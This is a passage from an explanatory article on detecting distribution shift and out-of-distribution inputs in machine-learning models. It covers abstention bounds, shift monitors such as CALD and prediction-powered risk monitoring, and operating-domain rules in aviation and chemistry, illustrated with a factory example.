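cost of abstaining × distance between the training and test distributions

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.2 and the distance is 0.3, the extra loss is at most 0.06. The paper's title uses OOD in the broad sense.

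Rejectron assumes a program that can always find the best-fitting rule, which is intractable for many simple types of rule. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares Rejectron's approach with a cruder one that accepts or rejects a whole test set. It proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for one gives an efficient method for the other. Both are probably intractable even for rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary.

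There are two ways around this. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives faster algorithms for well-behaved training distributions. Klivans and colleagues show that flat boundaries become tractable if the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. A laboratory that can make and measure a part of any width can do this.

A system that abstains also needs someone to take over. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) looks at *imitation learning*, where a system copies an expert's actions, and treats abstention as a hand-off to an expert.

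### Monitoring a stream

An in-support shift, like the factory's change in orders, can be detected only across many inputs, and it may be harmless. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often track changes in the inputs because labels arrive late, even though these changes are only weakly related to loss of accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect only harmful shifts in batches of 128 rows. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of a transformer for tabular data to contradict the model's original predictions on the new batch while still predicting correctly on some labelled familiar rows. These two goals conflict less when the new batch is unfamiliar, so the loss on the labelled rows falls further than it does with a familiar batch. CALD raises an alarm if this loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs with familiar batches.

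The evaluation of CALD covered 14 shifts and two transformers, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. It is unclear how many rows were out-of-support. With the better transformer for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh. It raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches in four of the seven harmless shifts. In two others, which involved records of bank marketing and of diabetes patients, it raised false alarms on more than 90% of batches.

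These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate using known shifted data, although a fixed rate gave similar average results. A shift affects accuracy only through how many inputs it moves into or out of the region where the model is wrong. A monitor can't locate that region without labels, so it raises false alarms.

### Changes that only new labels reveal

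When the factory's supplier switched to a stiffer alloy, the responses changed but the widths did not. Anything computed from the widths alone, including the model's features, predictions and confidence and any score based on them, therefore has the same distribution before and after the switch.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by simulating changes of this type, which moved none of its label-free measures. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that explanations of a model's predictions also stay the same. Weighting by the density ratio has no effect either, because the ratio is 1 everywhere.

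If inputs and answers change together, unlabelled data still can't determine the new answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no method can then guarantee a hit rate for each class without new labels or further assumptions.

A few true labels can go further with help from a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label the remaining inputs and use the true labels to correct its bias. In the simplest version,

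estimated risk = apparent risk on unlabelled inputs + (true risk − apparent risk) on labelled inputs

The apparent error rate is the error rate measured against the second model's labels. If it is 12% on the unlabelled inputs, and the labelled inputs have a true error rate of 20% and an apparent rate of 15%, the estimated error rate is 12 + (20 − 15) = 17%. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average risk since deployment exceeds the normal risk by more than a set tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however poor the second model is.

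In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. On CIFAR-10 photos with growing noise, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 800, while one without true labels never did. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. All the inputs had correct answers, but it is unclear how many were OOS. The second model brought the alarm forward somewhat, but the system still handled more than 2,500 photos in the first experiment and 3,500 questions in the second between the crossing and the new monitor's alarm.

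Small changes take even longer to detect. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer only when confident and must prove that at least 90% of those answers are right. One test left the requests to a text classifier unchanged but turned 2.5% of its confident, correct answers into errors. Within 2,000 probes, the monitor detected the change only 11.3% of the time. It labelled 5% of traffic, which would be 100 labels from 2,000 requests. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, 100 labels contain 2.5 more errors on average, hardly more than the usual chance variation of about 2.2.

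With 5% of the outcomes changed, fresh labels restored 91% precision, but the system could answer only about half of the requests. With 10% changed, it could no longer prove its reliability and stopped answering altogether.

Even without a shift, such proof can require many labels. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered examples give an 80% chance of proving that the error rate is below 10%:

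| Groups that each need proof | True error rate | Labelled answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The last figure is so high because 9% is hard to tell from 10%. A developer who wants separate guarantees for many patient groups therefore needs a model that is comfortably better than the target.

### Operating limits in engineering and chemistry

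Safety engineers start from the conditions in which a system may operate, which they call its *operational design domain*. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, developers state these conditions before they collect training data, then build a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe within them. The argument doesn't hold outside the domain, so a monitor has to detect when the system leaves it. Developers also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, including the immediate action and the later investigation.

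The domain plays much the same role as the input space. The review's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so it is OOD in the narrow sense. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the domain but poorly covered. It is ID if the training distribution includes it, while a European sign missing from that distribution is OOS. The detector may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough images of it, which is an ID failure. When a car meets any of these signs, it can't just withhold a prediction and keep driving, so the response has to include a safe action such as slowing down.

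In its guidance for aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the operating domain of a machine-learning component by listing the domain's parameters and their ranges. It also asks for monitoring of the inputs' range and distribution. A range check can catch a reading of −3 cm, but detecting a gap at 2.5 cm or a change in the mix of parts requires a check on the distribution.

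Chemists have an older version of the idea. They use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and the OECD's 2004 principles for validating these models require a defined *applicability domain*, the range of chemicals for which the predictions are reliable. Under European chemicals law, such a prediction can replace a test only if the substance falls inside the model's domain and other conditions are met. If the substance falls outside the domain, a company needs other evidence, such as a laboratory test.

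A common way to draw the domain for a linear model is *leverage*, a relative of the Mahalanobis distance. With one feature and n training examples, it is

leverage(x) = 1/n + (x − average)² / Σ(xᵢ − average)²

A common warning level for leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training examples. For a straight line with two coefficients fitted to 100 parts from the factory, the level is 0.06. A 7 cm part has a leverage of about 0.09, so it gets a warning. A 2.5 cm part falls in the gap in the training data but gets no warning, because 2.5 cm is the average width, where leverage has its lowest possible value of 0.01.
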